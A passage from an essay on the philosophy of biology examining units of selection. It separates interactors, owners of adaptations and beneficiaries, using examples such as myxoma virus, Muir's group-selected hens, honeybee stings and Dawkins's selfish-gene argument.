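Later work has changed how the lowest level is understood. According to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, *t* is a block of linked genes, held together by DNA inversions, that takes up about a third of chromosome 17. Carrier males make equal numbers of *t* and normal sperm, but the block damages the tails of the normal ones. *Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system* links *t* to a tendency to move away from home, which would help it re-enter groups that had lost it.

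### The Myxoma virus

The myxoma virus clearly became milder. According to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, slightly milder strains had taken over within two years of the virus's release in 1950, even though the authorities kept releasing the deadlier kind. These milder strains still killed 90 to 99 percent of infected rabbits, but more slowly. Kerr, Liu and colleagues (2015) explain in *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* that rabbits' immune systems could control the mildest strains, so moderately mild ones came to dominate.

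Lewontin attributed the change to group selection, with the virus in each rabbit as one group. Other biologists, including Douglas Futuyma and Michael Gilpin, attributed it to selection among individual virus particles. Lloyd pointed out in the 1980s that both models predict a milder virus, and that nobody had found out whether each rabbit contained one strain or a mixture, which was the fact needed to choose between them.

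In the burrow example, the silent and alarm cases differ only in the mixed pair. Without that pair, each animal's fitness would be the same in both cases, so no statistical method could tell them apart. Likewise, if every rabbit contained a single strain, each particle's own character would match its group's character exactly. Contextual analysis therefore needs some rabbits with mixed infections, where researchers can see whether a mild particle does worse among deadly ones.

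Lewontin proposed one test. A rabbit flea can spread the virus even after the rabbit has died, so he predicted that introducing the flea would stop the virus from becoming milder. A trial was under way in 1970. But if fleas can leave the corpse, the virus loses less by killing a rabbit quickly, whether we count the loss to particles or to groups of them. So the result could have confirmed the role of transmission without identifying the interactor.

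Researchers can now look for mixtures of strains directly. *Simultaneous detection of classic and natural recombinant myxoma virus strains* describes samples from two hares found dead in Hungary in October 2025. An earlier analysis of two genes had identified one strain but could not have revealed a second. Further tests detected two. The original debate lacked this kind of information, although these were hares rather than Australian rabbits, and detecting two strains in a sample does not show how either one fared.

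### Williams's parsimony rule

Lloyd blamed the missing data partly on a rule that George Williams set in 1966. Williams wrote that biologists explaining an adaptation should "assume the adequacy of the simplest form of natural selection", meaning selection between alternative alleles, unless the evidence clearly shows that it is not enough. Lloyd objected that such evidence "is not found, it is created", because someone has to record what each group consists of and how much it contributes to the next generation. A biologist who follows the rule has no reason to collect these data, and without them no one can show that the simplest explanation is inadequate.

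Williams agreed with Lloyd about the virus. Reviewing her book in 1990, he wrote that her analysis of group selection in this case made "more sense than any other I have seen". In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Lloyd takes this to mean that he had accepted groups as interactors even where they have no adaptations of their own. This is her account of an opponent's concession, though his later work on selection among species and lineages did use the distinction.

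Part of the rule is worth keeping. The silent case shows that individual selection alone can easily produce a difference between groups, and contextual analysis guards against mistaking such a difference for group selection by attributing to the group only what individual traits leave unexplained. But biologists misuse the rule when they treat it as a reason not to look for group selection.

### Is "cohesive whole" too vague?

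Some philosophers object that Hull's phrase "cohesive whole" is too vague to apply, or that the groups in question are not cohesive enough to qualify. The encyclopedia lists Austin Booth, Bourrat and Okasha among these critics. Lloyd finds the charge of vagueness surprising, given how precise the statistics are. On her view, cohesion requires that the members of a group meet some part of their environment jointly, so that a trait of the group affects fitness in a way that lower-level traits do not account for. Contextual analysis can detect such an effect. The members need not be physically bound together or well designed as a unit.

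This reply works once someone has decided which individuals make up the group, which the regression does not do. In the marmot study, an algorithm assigned each animal to one group according to the burrows and other places it shared with others. The researchers then added each adult male to every group containing a member he had interacted with. Other sensible ways of grouping the animals might have produced different coefficients.

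One of Philson and colleagues' own illustrations is a harder case for Lloyd. A flower's success may depend on the height of the stems around it as well as on its own height, and a regression could measure both effects exactly. But each flower is at the center of a slightly different neighborhood, and these neighborhoods overlap, so none of them lives or dies as a unit. Whether or not Hull's phrase is vague, it excludes these neighborhoods as interactors, while a group coefficient alone would include them. The virus in a rabbit is easier to classify because the rabbit's body marks the boundary of the group, and when the rabbit dies, every virus particle inside it loses its chance of reaching another rabbit by mosquito.

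## Which entity owns an adaptation?

The viruses in a rabbit may live or die as a group, but that does not give the group a feature comparable to an eye or a wing. An interactor does not need such a feature. Lloyd's third question is whether selection has also built one that belongs to the entity. She calls an entity with such a feature a "manifestor of adaptation"; a plainer term is the owner of the adaptation.

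### Moths and finches

Biologists and philosophers use "adaptation" in two senses, often without saying which. Lloyd names both in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A selection-product adaptation is any trait that is common because selection favored it. An engineering adaptation is a trait that selection has built up through successive modifications that improve its fit with the environment and take it beyond the population's original range of variation.

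The dark wings of the peppered moth are an adaptation only in the weaker sense. Some moths were already dark before soot covered the trees, and the same kind of dark moth became common afterward. Suárez and Lloyd (2023), in *Units of Selection*, say that nothing about the moths' biology changed except the proportions. The beaks of Darwin's finches are adaptations in the stronger sense. Selection continued for so long that several species evolved distinct beaks, each suited to particular seeds, in shapes that no bird in the ancestral population had.

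Mutation supplies some of the novelty, but selection can also produce new forms, even though it only favors some existing variants over others. It does this by making rare alleles common enough to occur together in one organism. Suppose that ten genes affect the depth of a beak, and that each has a "deep" allele carried by one bird in ten. For simplicity, suppose also that each bird has a single copy of each gene and inherits them independently. A bird with all ten deep alleles would hatch about once in ten billion times, so a population of a few thousand would have none. If selection raises each allele's frequency to 90 percent, about 35 percent of the birds will have all ten. Selection has only made each allele more common, as in the moths, but many birds now have a beak that no bird had before.

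The boundary between the two senses is not perfectly sharp. If the original range is measured before the first dark moth was born, dark wings lie outside it. Lloyd's definition still doesn't count them as an engineering adaptation, because it also requires modifications to accumulate, and the spread of a single mutation is not an accumulation. Accumulation is therefore a better sign of an engineering adaptation than novelty alone.

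The moth is already enough to separate ownership from interaction. It is an interactor, but this episode of selection gave it no engineering adaptation.

### Selection that loses

Selection at higher levels may also occur but produce no adaptation because it is too weak to prevail. In a hypothetical example, two herds each have 100 deer, some of which eat sparingly and so leave more food for the whole herd. The first herd has 60 sparing deer and the second has 40. If *p* is the sparing share of a herd, a sparing deer leaves 1 + 2*p* fawns and a greedy one leaves 2 + 2*p*.

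The first herd produces 260 fawns and the second 240, so selection among herds favors restraint. But within each herd, a greedy deer leaves one more fawn than a sparing one. If fawns take after their parents, the share of sparing deer falls from 60 to 51 percent in the first herd and from 40 to 30 percent in the second. Across both herds it falls from 50 to 41 percent, and if nothing else changes, restraint eventually disappears.

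Sober and Wilson (2011), in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, use a case of this kind, without the numbers, in which selfishness becomes universal in spite of group selection. They say it would be absurd to call this selfishness a group adaptation just because group selection occurred along the way. They accept what they call Williams' Principle, after George Williams, which states that an adaptation at a level requires selection at that level, but selection at a level does not guarantee an adaptation there.

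### The quarrel of the 1960s

Wynne-Edwards and Williams argued as if the rule held in both directions. Wynne-Edwards believed that animals limit their numbers for the good of the group, and concluded from this that selection acts on groups. That inference is sound under the one-way rule, but he had difficulty showing that the restraint was a group adaptation.

Williams attacked this premise by distinguishing adaptations from fortuitous benefits, a distinction that Sober and Wilson regard as one of his lasting contributions, though they disagree with him about group selection. Earthworms improve the soil, but their guts evolved because they feed the worm, and the better soil is a side effect. Falling back into the water keeps a flying fish alive, but it falls because it has weight, and there were never any weightless fish for selection to eliminate. A bird that lays fewer eggs in a poor year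 may be laying as many as it can feed once they hatch. If so, the behavior keeps the flock within its food supply but did not evolve for that reason.

This was a good argument against group adaptations but a poor one against group selection, because under the one-way rule a lack of group adaptations does not show that groups are not interactors. Sewall Wright made this complaint in 1980 when, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objected to biologists who concluded from the rarity of group adaptations that "natural selection is practically wholly genic".

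Sober and Wilson report that Williams, in his 1966 book, denied that group adaptations exist but accepted one well-documented case of group selection, the *t* allele in house mice. The extinction of groups can affect how common the allele is without giving groups of mice any adaptation for dealing with it.

The test of group selection that Maynard Smith proposed in 1976 had the same weakness. He thought selection among groups would work best where groups are small, few animals migrate, and groups with a selfish allele die out quickly. The ultimate test was whether such populations showed "self-sacrificing" or "prudent" behavior more often than others. This test can detect group selection that prevails, but it would not detect it in the two herds of deer, where prudent behavior disappeared even though selection among herds favored it throughout.

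Some later biologists also made adaptation part of the definition of group selection. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, which reports an experiment on Japanese quail, describes classical group selection as the reproduction or extinction of entire groups "yielding group-level adaptations". Under that definition, if groups reproduce and die out at different rates but acquire no adaptations, group selection has not occurred.

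### Muir's hens

Chicken breeders had long chosen hens by their individual egg production, but by the 1980s the gains were small. Hens in crowded cages attacked one another, many died, and farmers trimmed their beaks to limit the damage. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir 1996) describes an experiment that began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. Muir housed the daughters of each cockerel together, then selected or rejected the whole family according to how the group did. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that each cage held nine birds. For comparison, Muir kept an unselected line with about as many breeding birds, housing its hens one to a cage.

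The selected line changed quickly:

| Measure in the group cages | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Annual mortality | 68% (generation 2) | 8.8% (generation 6) |
| Days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 living hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total weight of eggs per hen | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

The weight of individual eggs did not change. Mortality in the sixth generation was close to the 9.1 percent among unselected hens that lived alone, so Muir suggested that group selection may have made beak trimming unnecessary.

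The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a rise in egg-laying productivity of "up to 60%" in six generations, which matches neither of Muir's measures. Eggs per hen housed rose by 160 percent, while the daily rate among living hens rose by about 31 percent. The first measure rose more because it counts every hen that started the year, including those that died. Multiplying the days survived by the daily rate gives about 88 eggs per hen at the start and 237 at the end, close to the reported totals. If the hens had lived longer but laid at the old rate, the final figure would have been about 181. Longer survival therefore accounts for well over half of the gain.

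The experiment shows that groups can be effective interactors, though Muir made them so by having a hen's chance of contributing to the next generation depend on how her whole cage did. Because the cages held sisters and half-sisters, a hen that left her cagemates alone also spared her relatives, so the result does not separate group selection from kin selection. Michael Wade's experiments on flour beetles, which he grouped at random, indicate that groups can respond to selection even when their members are not close relatives. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, he selected some groups for larger populations and others for smaller ones. Both kinds of selection worked, while selection on individual beetles did not.

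Whether Muir's groups of hens also came to own an adaptation depends on what "adaptation" means. Low mortality became common because Muir selected groups that had it, so it is a selection-product adaptation of the group. The evidence for an engineering adaptation is much weaker. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, which suggests that selection was mainly sorting variation the line already had. The hens in groups also eventually survived about as well as hens on their own, so they may only have stopped harming one another, without evolving any new way of working together. Better evidence would be a behavior that none of the founding birds showed and that had evolved step by step.

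A honeybee colony is a stronger candidate for owning an adaptation. A bee can die from using its barbed sting, but the sting protects the colony. Suárez and Lloyd treat the colony as the owner because the sting makes sense as a design for defending the colony, not for keeping the bee alive. The example also shows that the owner of an adaptation need not be the entity whose body carries it.

### What a species would need

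Paleontologists repeated the dispute over groups, this time about species. In the 1980s Elisabeth Vrba required species to have "emergent properties" to count as units of selection, a requirement she took explicitly from Maynard Smith's analysis of groups. An emergent trait arises from interaction among a thing's parts, whereas an aggregate trait is only a sum, average or spread of the parts' own traits. Niles Eldredge rejected some proposed cases because frequencies of organisms' traits "simply do not make convincing higher-level adaptations".

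Gould and Lloyd replied that species selection requires only that a trait affect the species' own fitness, meaning how long the species lasts or how many daughter species it leaves. They call this emergent fitness. The trait itself may be an aggregate of organisms' traits, and it may have arisen for reasons that have nothing to do with species.

Their main example is variability. If some deer in one species have thick coats and others thin ones, while all deer in another species have medium coats, the varied species is more likely to have some survivors after a run of very cold winters followed by a run of very hot summers. A single deer cannot be variable in this way, so the trait belongs to the species. But the trait is only a spread of individual coats, and we need not suppose that it evolved to protect the species from extinction.

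One species may outlast another simply because its members are better at surviving, just as a pair of watchful animals may do well without either helping the other. The requirement that the species have its own component of fitness is meant to exclude such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites Todd Grantham's argument that selection among species can favor an aggregate trait that selection among organisms opposes. Adding up the advantages of individual organisms would then predict the wrong outcome for the species. This is a good reason to think that species can be interactors, although biologists still have to show for each trait that the species-level effect exists.

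Gould once preferred emergent traits as the criterion, but Lloyd persuaded him to change his mind, partly for a practical reason. To show that a trait is emergent, a researcher usually has to know its ancestral history in detail, and the fossil record seldom preserves that much. A researcher can look for a trait's effect on the survival of species without knowing where the trait came from.

Gould and Lloyd also explain why species should have few adaptations of their own. An organism depends on parts that work together, so it has evolved ways of preventing its cells from competing. Failures of these can lead to cancer. A species holds together mainly because its members breed with one another and not with outsiders. Selection among its members rarely threatens it and often helps it, so it has no need to suppress them. A species therefore acquires many useful traits that evolved for other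 reasons at the level of organisms.

Gould and Vrba had earlier named such traits "exaptations". Their standard example is the feather, which they say evolved to keep animals warm and only later served for flight. Variability would be an exaptation of the species if it arose at a lower level and then happened to help the species survive. Gould and Lloyd conclude that species often act as interactors but do not often own engineering adaptations. The second claim is a prediction from how species are organized; they did not count the species that have such adaptations.

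### Williams changes his mind

Williams eventually moved away from the view that higher levels need adaptations to matter. His later work on species and lineages used the distinction between interactors and owners, and Sober and Wilson say his 1992 book tempered his earlier individualism.

Williams did not fully accept his critics' view. Gould and Lloyd call his 1992 account of interactors the finest ever written, but complain that he then placed the cause of evolution in a separate "codical" realm of replicating information. These reports all come from defenders of higher-level selection, who had reason to welcome his concessions, but his change of position is still good evidence that the distinction did not just serve one side of the debate. He could accept selection among groups and lineages without giving up his high standard for what counts as an adaptation.

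### Superorganisms

In 2009, Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen, who study social behavior mainly through kin selection, proposed a stricter test of group ownership. As Sober and Wilson describe it, Gardner and Grafen accept that group selection occurs and ask when its product justifies calling the group a "unit of adaptation". A group of clones qualifies because its members are genetically identical, which leaves selection no differences to act on within the group, so it can act only between groups. Gardner and Grafen call a group that is adapted as a whole a superorganism.

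Gardner and Grafen apply a less strict standard to individual organisms. It uses inclusive fitness, which counts an organism's own reproduction and its effects on the reproduction of others, giving more weight to closer relatives. They hold that selection leads individuals to behave as if they were trying to maximize inclusive fitness, however strong selection among groups may be. The individual is therefore always a unit of adaptation, while the group is one only in special circumstances.

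Sober and Wilson object that this breaks Williams' Principle. The alarm calls in the burrows illustrate the objection. Both animals in a pair benefited equally from a call, so selection acted only between pairs. Calling would still spread to the whole population, and under Gardner and Grafen's proposal it would count as an adaptation of the individual, even though there had been no individual selection.

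The objection succeeds if an adaptation belongs to the level where selection produced it. Gardner and Grafen could answer that they want to know what an animal's behavior appears to be designed for, and inclusive fitness may be a good guide to that. But in their theory, relatedness can mean any genetic correlation between interacting animals, whether or not they are family. Nearly any helpful behavior that evolves can then count as a way for the helper to spread its own genes. A biologist can no longer infer from the label "individual adaptation" whether individuals or groups were competing.

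Sober and Wilson prefer a symmetrical test. They ask what would evolve if only group selection acted, and what would evolve if only individual selection acted. In the two herds of deer, group selection alone would produce universal restraint, and individual selection alone would produce universal greed. If the actual outcome is at or near universal restraint, restraint is a group adaptation. If it is at or near universal greed, greed is an individual adaptation. They leave open what to call an outcome halfway between.

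The test identifies which level of selection prevailed, but not whether selection built anything. Restraint could spread from half the deer to all of them without any deer being more restrained than the most restrained ones at the start. In Lloyd's terms, the herd would then own a selection-product adaptation, like the moth's dark wings. Claiming an engineering adaptation would require evidence that modifications accumulated because they helped the herd.

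Policing raises a different problem. In some insect societies, workers punish or prevent breeding by other workers, which reduces conflict within the colony. Gardner and Grafen say that policing cannot be a group adaptation, because the superorganism exists only after policing is in place. Sober and Wilson reply that groups can be selected before they are superorganisms. Groups with more policing may do better than groups with less, even while each group still has considerable internal conflict. If policing spreads for that reason, it can be a group adaptation that helped to make the superorganism. Their reply is convincing about the order of events, since selection can act on a loose group and make it more organized. It would be odd to deny that the adaptation belongs to the group because the group was not yet a superorganism when selection began.

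### Unity of purpose

In a 2018 book, Okasha considered when biologists may treat an evolved entity as an agent with goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he requires "unity-of-purpose", meaning that the entity's evolved traits "contribute to a single overall goal". A deer's legs, lungs and eyes all help it survive and reproduce, so biologists can usefully ask what the deer is trying to do. A herd whose members compete for the same grass fails this test, because traits that help one deer may hurt another.

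Unity of purpose is a requirement on the whole entity, and an entity can fall short of it while still owning a particular trait. A male mouse with one *t* allele has legs, eyes and ears that serve the animal, but the *t* block promotes only its own transmission. If unity of purpose had to be complete, the mouse would not qualify as an agent, although its eyes are plainly still its adaptations. Suárez and Lloyd accordingly treat Okasha's agents as a subclass of owners, in which selection has optimized several traits over a long history. They give humans and their eyes as an example. On this view, an entity that is not an agent could still own adaptations.

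Lloyd objects more broadly that this style of research keeps merging ownership with interaction. Her clearest example is a 2012 analysis of group adaptation by Okasha and Paternotte. They combined contextual analysis with an account of causes, which she considers a persuasive way to identify an interactor, but concluded that they had found an engineering adaptation of the kind Williams had in mind. If she describes their argument correctly, the conclusion does not follow. A positive group coefficient can show that a sparing deer does better in a sparing herd, but not that generations of selection have built a mechanism for sharing food.

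The objection applies less well to the other proposals. Gardner and Grafen separate levels of selection from levels of adaptation, and their mistake about policing is to require that a group be a full superorganism before it can own an adaptation. Lloyd herself says that Okasha's work on agents more or less reintroduces her distinction between interactors and owners. But Okasha's talk of a single overall goal also raises the question of who benefits, because a goal suggests a beneficiary, and the animal that has a trait may not be the one that gains from it in the long run.

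## Who benefits from selection in the long run?

A deer that can outrun wolves benefits from its own speed, so in the everyday sense the owner of an adaptation is also its beneficiary. Lloyd's beneficiary question, however, is about what benefits from selection in the long run. Selection for speed can continue for thousands of generations, and each deer is alive for only a tiny part of that time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore separates the benefit of having an adaptation from the long-term benefit of the whole process, and calls whatever receives the long-term benefit the "ultimate beneficiary".

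In a herd of deer, the two obvious candidates for the long-term beneficiary are the lineage as a whole and the alleles that survive within it. Lloyd found no author who chose the lineage. Dawkins chose the alleles, and this choice shaped his answers to the other three questions.

### Dawkins's survival argument

Dawkins wanted to identify "the entity for whose benefit adaptations may be said to exist". His argument has five steps:

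1. Adaptations exist for the good of something.
2. Selection takes many generations to build an adaptation, so only something that lasts through the process can be that something.
3. Organisms and groups do not last that long.
4. Replicators do last, in the form of copies.
5. Adaptations therefore exist for the good of replicators.

Dawkins also inferred that replicators are the true owners of adaptations. In his view, a deer has its long legs only briefly, as an instrument for preserving alleles.

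The phrase "for the good of" sounds as if genes have purposes, which Dawkins denied. He opens *Replicators and Vehicles* by saying that wings are for flying and webs are for catching insects, but that DNA is not for anything and "just is". In *In defence of selfish genes* he repeats a definition from his first book, in which an entity's welfare is its "chances of survival". By that definition long legs benefit the deer as well as the allele, and the deer is excluded only by the requirement that a beneficiary must last.

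It is not obvious why a beneficiary must last. A bridge can stand for three centuries and benefit thousands of travelers, none of whom lives that long. Long legs could likewise benefit each deer that has them. Dawkins could reply that a dead deer's escape does not explain why deer have long legs today, whereas the alleles it left behind do. But the deer left those alleles because it escaped, so a full explanation includes both the escape and the alleles. His reply is a good reason to say that gains accumulate in the alleles, but it does not show that only alleles benefit.

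Dawkins is right that sexual organisms do not persist as alleles do. Without inbreeding, a deer's descendant ten generations later gets on average only one in 1,024 of its alleles from that deer. But lineages can outlast alleles. If the allele for speed replaces the allele for slowness, the slowness allele is gone but the deer lineage remains. To exclude lineages, Dawkins has to require that a beneficiary keep its structure while it lasts. Since keeping its structure through copying is what makes something a replicator, his conclusion then follows almost by definition.

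Lloyd also objects that, strictly speaking, replicators do not survive either; only their copies do. Each new DNA molecule keeps only one strand of the old one, so after ten rounds of copying, only two of the 1,024 molecules contain a strand of the original. Only the sequence lasts. Lloyd concludes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Dawkins's replicators may have to be information of some kind, not biological objects. She also suggests that reproducers, which pass on some of their own material, would be more accurately described as survivors. That change would not help Dawkins, because a doe is a reproducer too. If a line of materially connected descendants counts as surviving, a line of deer survives just as a line of DNA molecules does.

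### Must a beneficiary start the causal chain?

The survival criterion also counts too many replicators as beneficiaries. Suppose a stretch of DNA with no effect on the body lies beside the allele for speed. Fawns nearly always inherit the two together, so the stretch becomes common and lasts as long as the allele does, but nobody would say that deer have long legs for its sake.

Dawkins excluded such cases by limiting his claim to active germ-line replicators, which influence their own chance of being copied. Lloyd describes this as an added premise about agency: a beneficiary must not only benefit from the trait but also start the causal chain that leads to it.

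The added premise deals with idle DNA but fits badly with the point about copies. A DNA molecule in a fertilized egg can help cause long legs, but only its sequence lasts, and the sequence has effects only through the molecules that carry it. Dawkins could answer that a sequence becomes more common because of the average effects of those molecules. That is a reasonable account of how an allele spreads, but it no longer describes a single thing that both starts the causal chain and survives to the end.

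It is also hard to say where the causal chain starts. An allele has no effect until a cell expresses it, and a fawn's first cell came from its mother. There is still good reason to single out the allele, because differences between alleles can explain inherited differences between deer, but that explanation doesn't need to mention who benefits.

Brandon objected in 1985 that an account cannot explain an adaptation if it places the adaptation at one level and the beneficiary at another. Lloyd sympathizes, but she thinks his conclusion depends on definitions that Dawkins would reject.

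### What Dawkins did not deny

Dawkins accepted that selection acts on vehicles, and he called vehicle selection and replicator survival "two aspects of the same process". A biologist can therefore accept his view of the beneficiary and still study whether selection acts on deer, herds or both.

In a passage quoted in Lloyd's handbook chapter, he expects adaptations that preserve a group, to the extent that the genes in it benefit from its survival. He added that the "basic beneficiary" would still be the gene. His argument is about what ultimately benefits from such adaptations, so it does not count against group selection or group adaptation.

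Lloyd thinks Dawkins lost sight of the separation between these questions when he attacked the idea of the vehicle. He mainly targeted what he called the Central Theorem, the view that each organism behaves so as to maximize its own inclusive fitness. On this view, the organism is the interactor, the beneficiary and the owner of adaptations. Lloyd finds Dawkins's arguments against it persuasive, but they do not affect the work of a biologist like Wade, who wanted to know only whether selection among groups changes a population.

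### The honeybee's sting

When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, barbs hold the sting in the skin. The bee tears itself away and dies, while the sting left behind keeps pumping venom. Workers rarely reproduce, and the queen lays nearly all the eggs. The worker therefore gains nothing from using its sting, which makes the sting a useful case for all four questions.

The replicators are the alleles that affect the barbs. Most copies in a worker's body will not be passed on to later generations, like the DNA in a chicken's wing. The copies that can be passed on are in the queen, her stored sperm, the young queens and the males. The colony may also be a reproducer. When it swarms, the old queen leaves with many of the workers and the remaining bees raise a new queen, so both resulting colonies contain part of the old one.

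The colony is the best candidate for the interactor. Suppose 100 colonies have barbed stings and 100 have smooth ones, and raiders destroy 20 of the barbed colonies and 40 of the smooth ones. If each surviving colony then splits in two, there will be 160 barbed colonies and 120 smooth ones, raising the barbed share from 50 to 57 percent. Workers leave no offspring whether they die stinging or stay home, so all the selection in this example is between colonies.

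Dawkins accepts the colony as a vehicle, writing that it "looks and behaves like a truly integrated single vehicle", because the future of its genes depends largely on one queen's ovaries. Biologists who work with kin selection can describe the same events through the individual worker, who gives up her life but helps her mother produce more siblings. The two sides can agree about which colonies survive, but they disagree about whether to credit the result to the colony's fitness or to the worker's inclusive fitness.

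Ownership is more disputed. Suárez and Lloyd assign the sting to the colony, and Dawkins would ultimately assign it to the alleles. Gardner and Grafen would count the worker as a unit of adaptation whether or not the colony is one too. The answer also depends on which feature we mean. Many solitary wasps use stings to paralyze their prey, so having a sting is not evidence of a colony-level adaptation. The barbs that make a worker leave her sting behind are a better candidate.

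The worker is plainly not the beneficiary. The colony benefits in the everyday sense, since it keeps its honey and its young. Dawkins would say that the alleles for barbs benefit in the long run, because copies of them survive in the queen and her offspring. Someone else could say that the long-run beneficiary is the line of colonies that descend from one another by swarming. Each colony in that line eventually dies, but each DNA molecule in a line of copies is eventually destroyed too. Dawkins could insist that a long-run beneficiary must be copied accurately, and the other person could insist on material continuity instead. Further observation of bees would not settle this disagreement.

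### Is the question scientific?

The best defense of the beneficiary question is that it has helped biologists find things they might otherwise have missed. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* describes the "gene's-eye view" as combining population geneticists' habit of describing evolution as change in allele frequencies with the habit, among students of animal behavior, of treating animals as if they had goals. Dawkins joined the two when he asked "what is a single selfish gene trying to do?" He allowed such talk only if biologists could translate it back into ordinary causal terms.

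Selfish genetic elements, which are pieces of DNA that raise their own rate of transmission, often while harming their carriers, show what this way of thinking can explain. Suppose an allele reaches 85 percent of a male carrier's offspring, as the *t* allele does in mice, and the usual 50 percent of a female's. The average is 67.5 percent, or 1.35 times the normal share. While the allele is rare, it will spread if its carriers have more than about 74 percent as many offspring as other animals. It could therefore reduce their offspring by a quarter and still become more common, which a biologist who assumed that traits exist for the good of the organism would not expect.

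According to *Selfish genetic elements*, thinking of evolution as competition among replicators made it easier to see that genes in one organism can have different fates. *Selfish genetic elements and the gene's-eye view of evolution* (Ågren 2016) credits this approach with making sense of new observations and suggesting new hypotheses. *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* (Larracuente, Gould and Dyer 2026) reports that biologists once regarded selfish genetic elements as oddities but now find them across the tree of life. Researchers are also developing synthetic versions to suppress pests or change their traits.

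Ågren traced the history of the idea in *The Gene's Eye View of Evolution* (2021), which Dawkins praised for getting it right. The host of Preposterous Universe's *Arvid Ågren on the Gene's-Eye View of Evolution* introduces him as largely in favor of the view but ready to admit it is not the whole story. ProSocial World's *What Happened to Selfish Genes?* (2022), an interview about the book, suggests that biologists have greatly scaled down the original idea.

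Selfish elements may also have little effect on most organisms. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, modeled what happens when other genes can suppress them. The more an element harms the individual, the more likely suppression is to evolve, and the faster it spreads. Selection also pushes selfish elements toward greater harm, which makes suppression more likely. Biologists can therefore often treat an organism as if it were maximizing its own fitness, which makes the gene's-eye view less important in practice. But explaining why this works still requires following different genes separately, because a suppressor spreads when it reduces a harm that its own carriers would otherwise suffer.

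Lloyd doubts that the beneficiary question has any use in theory or research beyond correcting the Central Theorem. That correction can matter, because a reed warbler gains nothing from feeding a cuckoo chick, and a biologist who kept looking for a benefit to the warbler would be wasting time. Dawkins advised finding out whose inclusive fitness the behavior improves, which in this case is the cuckoo's. The biologist must still find out how the chick triggers feeding and whether chicks that do it better leave more descendants, but those are questions about interactors and adaptations.

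The same is true of selfish elements. An experimenter can measure how often an allele gets into sperm, what it does to the other sperm and how many offspring its carriers have. These measurements show what is copied and what interacts with the environment, but no further measurement would show that the allele is the ultimate beneficiary. Asking who benefits can lead to a good hypothesis, and the record on selfish elements is good evidence of that, but the hypothesis a biologist then tests is not about who benefits. Ågren himself notes that supporters of multilevel selection have also used selfish elements, so a biologist can study them without adopting Dawkins's view of who benefits.

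Dawkins partly agreed that his claim was not empirical. He called the debate over group and organismic selection "a factual dispute", while his own point was about what biologists "ought to mean" by a unit of selection.

In their 2023 book, Suárez and Lloyd count three kinds of unit, leaving out the beneficiary: the interactor, the owner of adaptations, and a single category for replicators, reproducers and reconstitutors. They define each kind by its causal role in selection and connect it to a research question and to the evidence that would answer it. This standard gives a good reason to exclude the beneficiary, because benefiting in the long run is a result of selection, and whatever an allele does to cause that result is already part of its role as a replicator or an interactor. But Suárez and Lloyd allow that there may be "perhaps four or more" kinds, and Lloyd's encyclopedia entry,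 revised in 2024, still lists the beneficiary among its four research questions.

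## Does the choice of unit look conventional because questions were mixed?

"Unit of selection" can mean several things, so two biologists can name different units for the same herd of deer without contradicting each other. One says the unit is the deer, because wolves chase whole deer. The other says it is the allele, because alleles are what deer pass on as copies. Neither doubts any of the other's observations. An onlooker might reason from this to conventionalism:

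1. The two biologists name different units of selection.
2. Each biologist's account fits all the evidence.
3. No further evidence could therefore show that either of them is wrong.
4. The choice between the deer and the allele is therefore a matter of convention.

Lloyd argues that biologists in this debate have been answering different questions. If she is right, their different answers do not show that the choice of unit is a matter of convention. Similarly, a deer can weigh 90 kilograms and be four years old, and we do not need a convention to choose between the two figures.

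We can test whether the choice of unit looks conventional because people mixed different questions by holding the question fixed. If that explanation is right, two people who answer the same question should either agree or have a disagreement that evidence could settle.

### Dawkins and the defenders of the organism

Dawkins encouraged the conventionalist reading. Boucher (2020), in *Pluralism, realism and the units of selection*, quotes him as writing in 1982 that his vision of life was "not provably more correct" than the orthodox one and that the two were equally correct. This attitude is nicknamed "neckercubing", after the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that people can see with either of two faces in front, and nothing in the drawing favors either view.

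Stephen Jay Gould objected in 2002 that Dawkins had confused causation with bookkeeping. Allele frequencies record which deer escaped but do not explain how. Gould thought it was a question of fact whether nearly all selection acts on organisms or selection acts at several levels.

Lloyd treats the dispute between Dawkins and the supporters of group selection as an easy case, and her treatment also applies to the dispute between Dawkins and Gould. Once each man's question is clear, they have little left to disagree about. Dawkins used "unit of selection" to mean a replicator, so no discovery about organisms or groups could make them units in his sense. Gould used it to mean an interactor. He had no reason to deny that deer pass on copies of alleles, and Dawkins accepted that selection acts on vehicles.

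They could still disagree about which entity to call the "unit of selection". That choice is conventional, but it concerns only the use of a term. Dawkins wanted to reserve the term for replicators because of his survival argument.

Dawkins also did not think the choice of level was always free. According to Boucher, he regarded the gene's view and the organism's view as two descriptions of the same facts, but thought group selection would be a different process, for which he saw no compelling evidence. He and Gould therefore disagreed about group selection as a factual matter concerning interactors.

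### Two schools of research on social behavior

Biologists who study social behavior have a similar dispute, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides them into two schools. Those in the Adaptationist school, who mostly work with kin selection, start from a trait that looks well designed, such as a helpful behavior that lowers the helper's own fitness. They ask what the trait is optimal for and how it could have evolved despite this disadvantage. Those in the Evolutionary Change school start from a population and ask how selection changes it, whether or not anything well designed results.

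The schools also build their models differently. Adaptationists follow R. A. Fisher, who typically assumed a large population that mates freely and alleles whose effects add up. The Evolutionary Change school follows Sewall Wright in dividing the population into small groups, and allows for alleles whose effects depend on other alleles. Its members also study how the genes of an animal's companions affect the animal. Among Muir's caged hens, for example, a hen's survival depended heavily on how aggressive her cagemates were.

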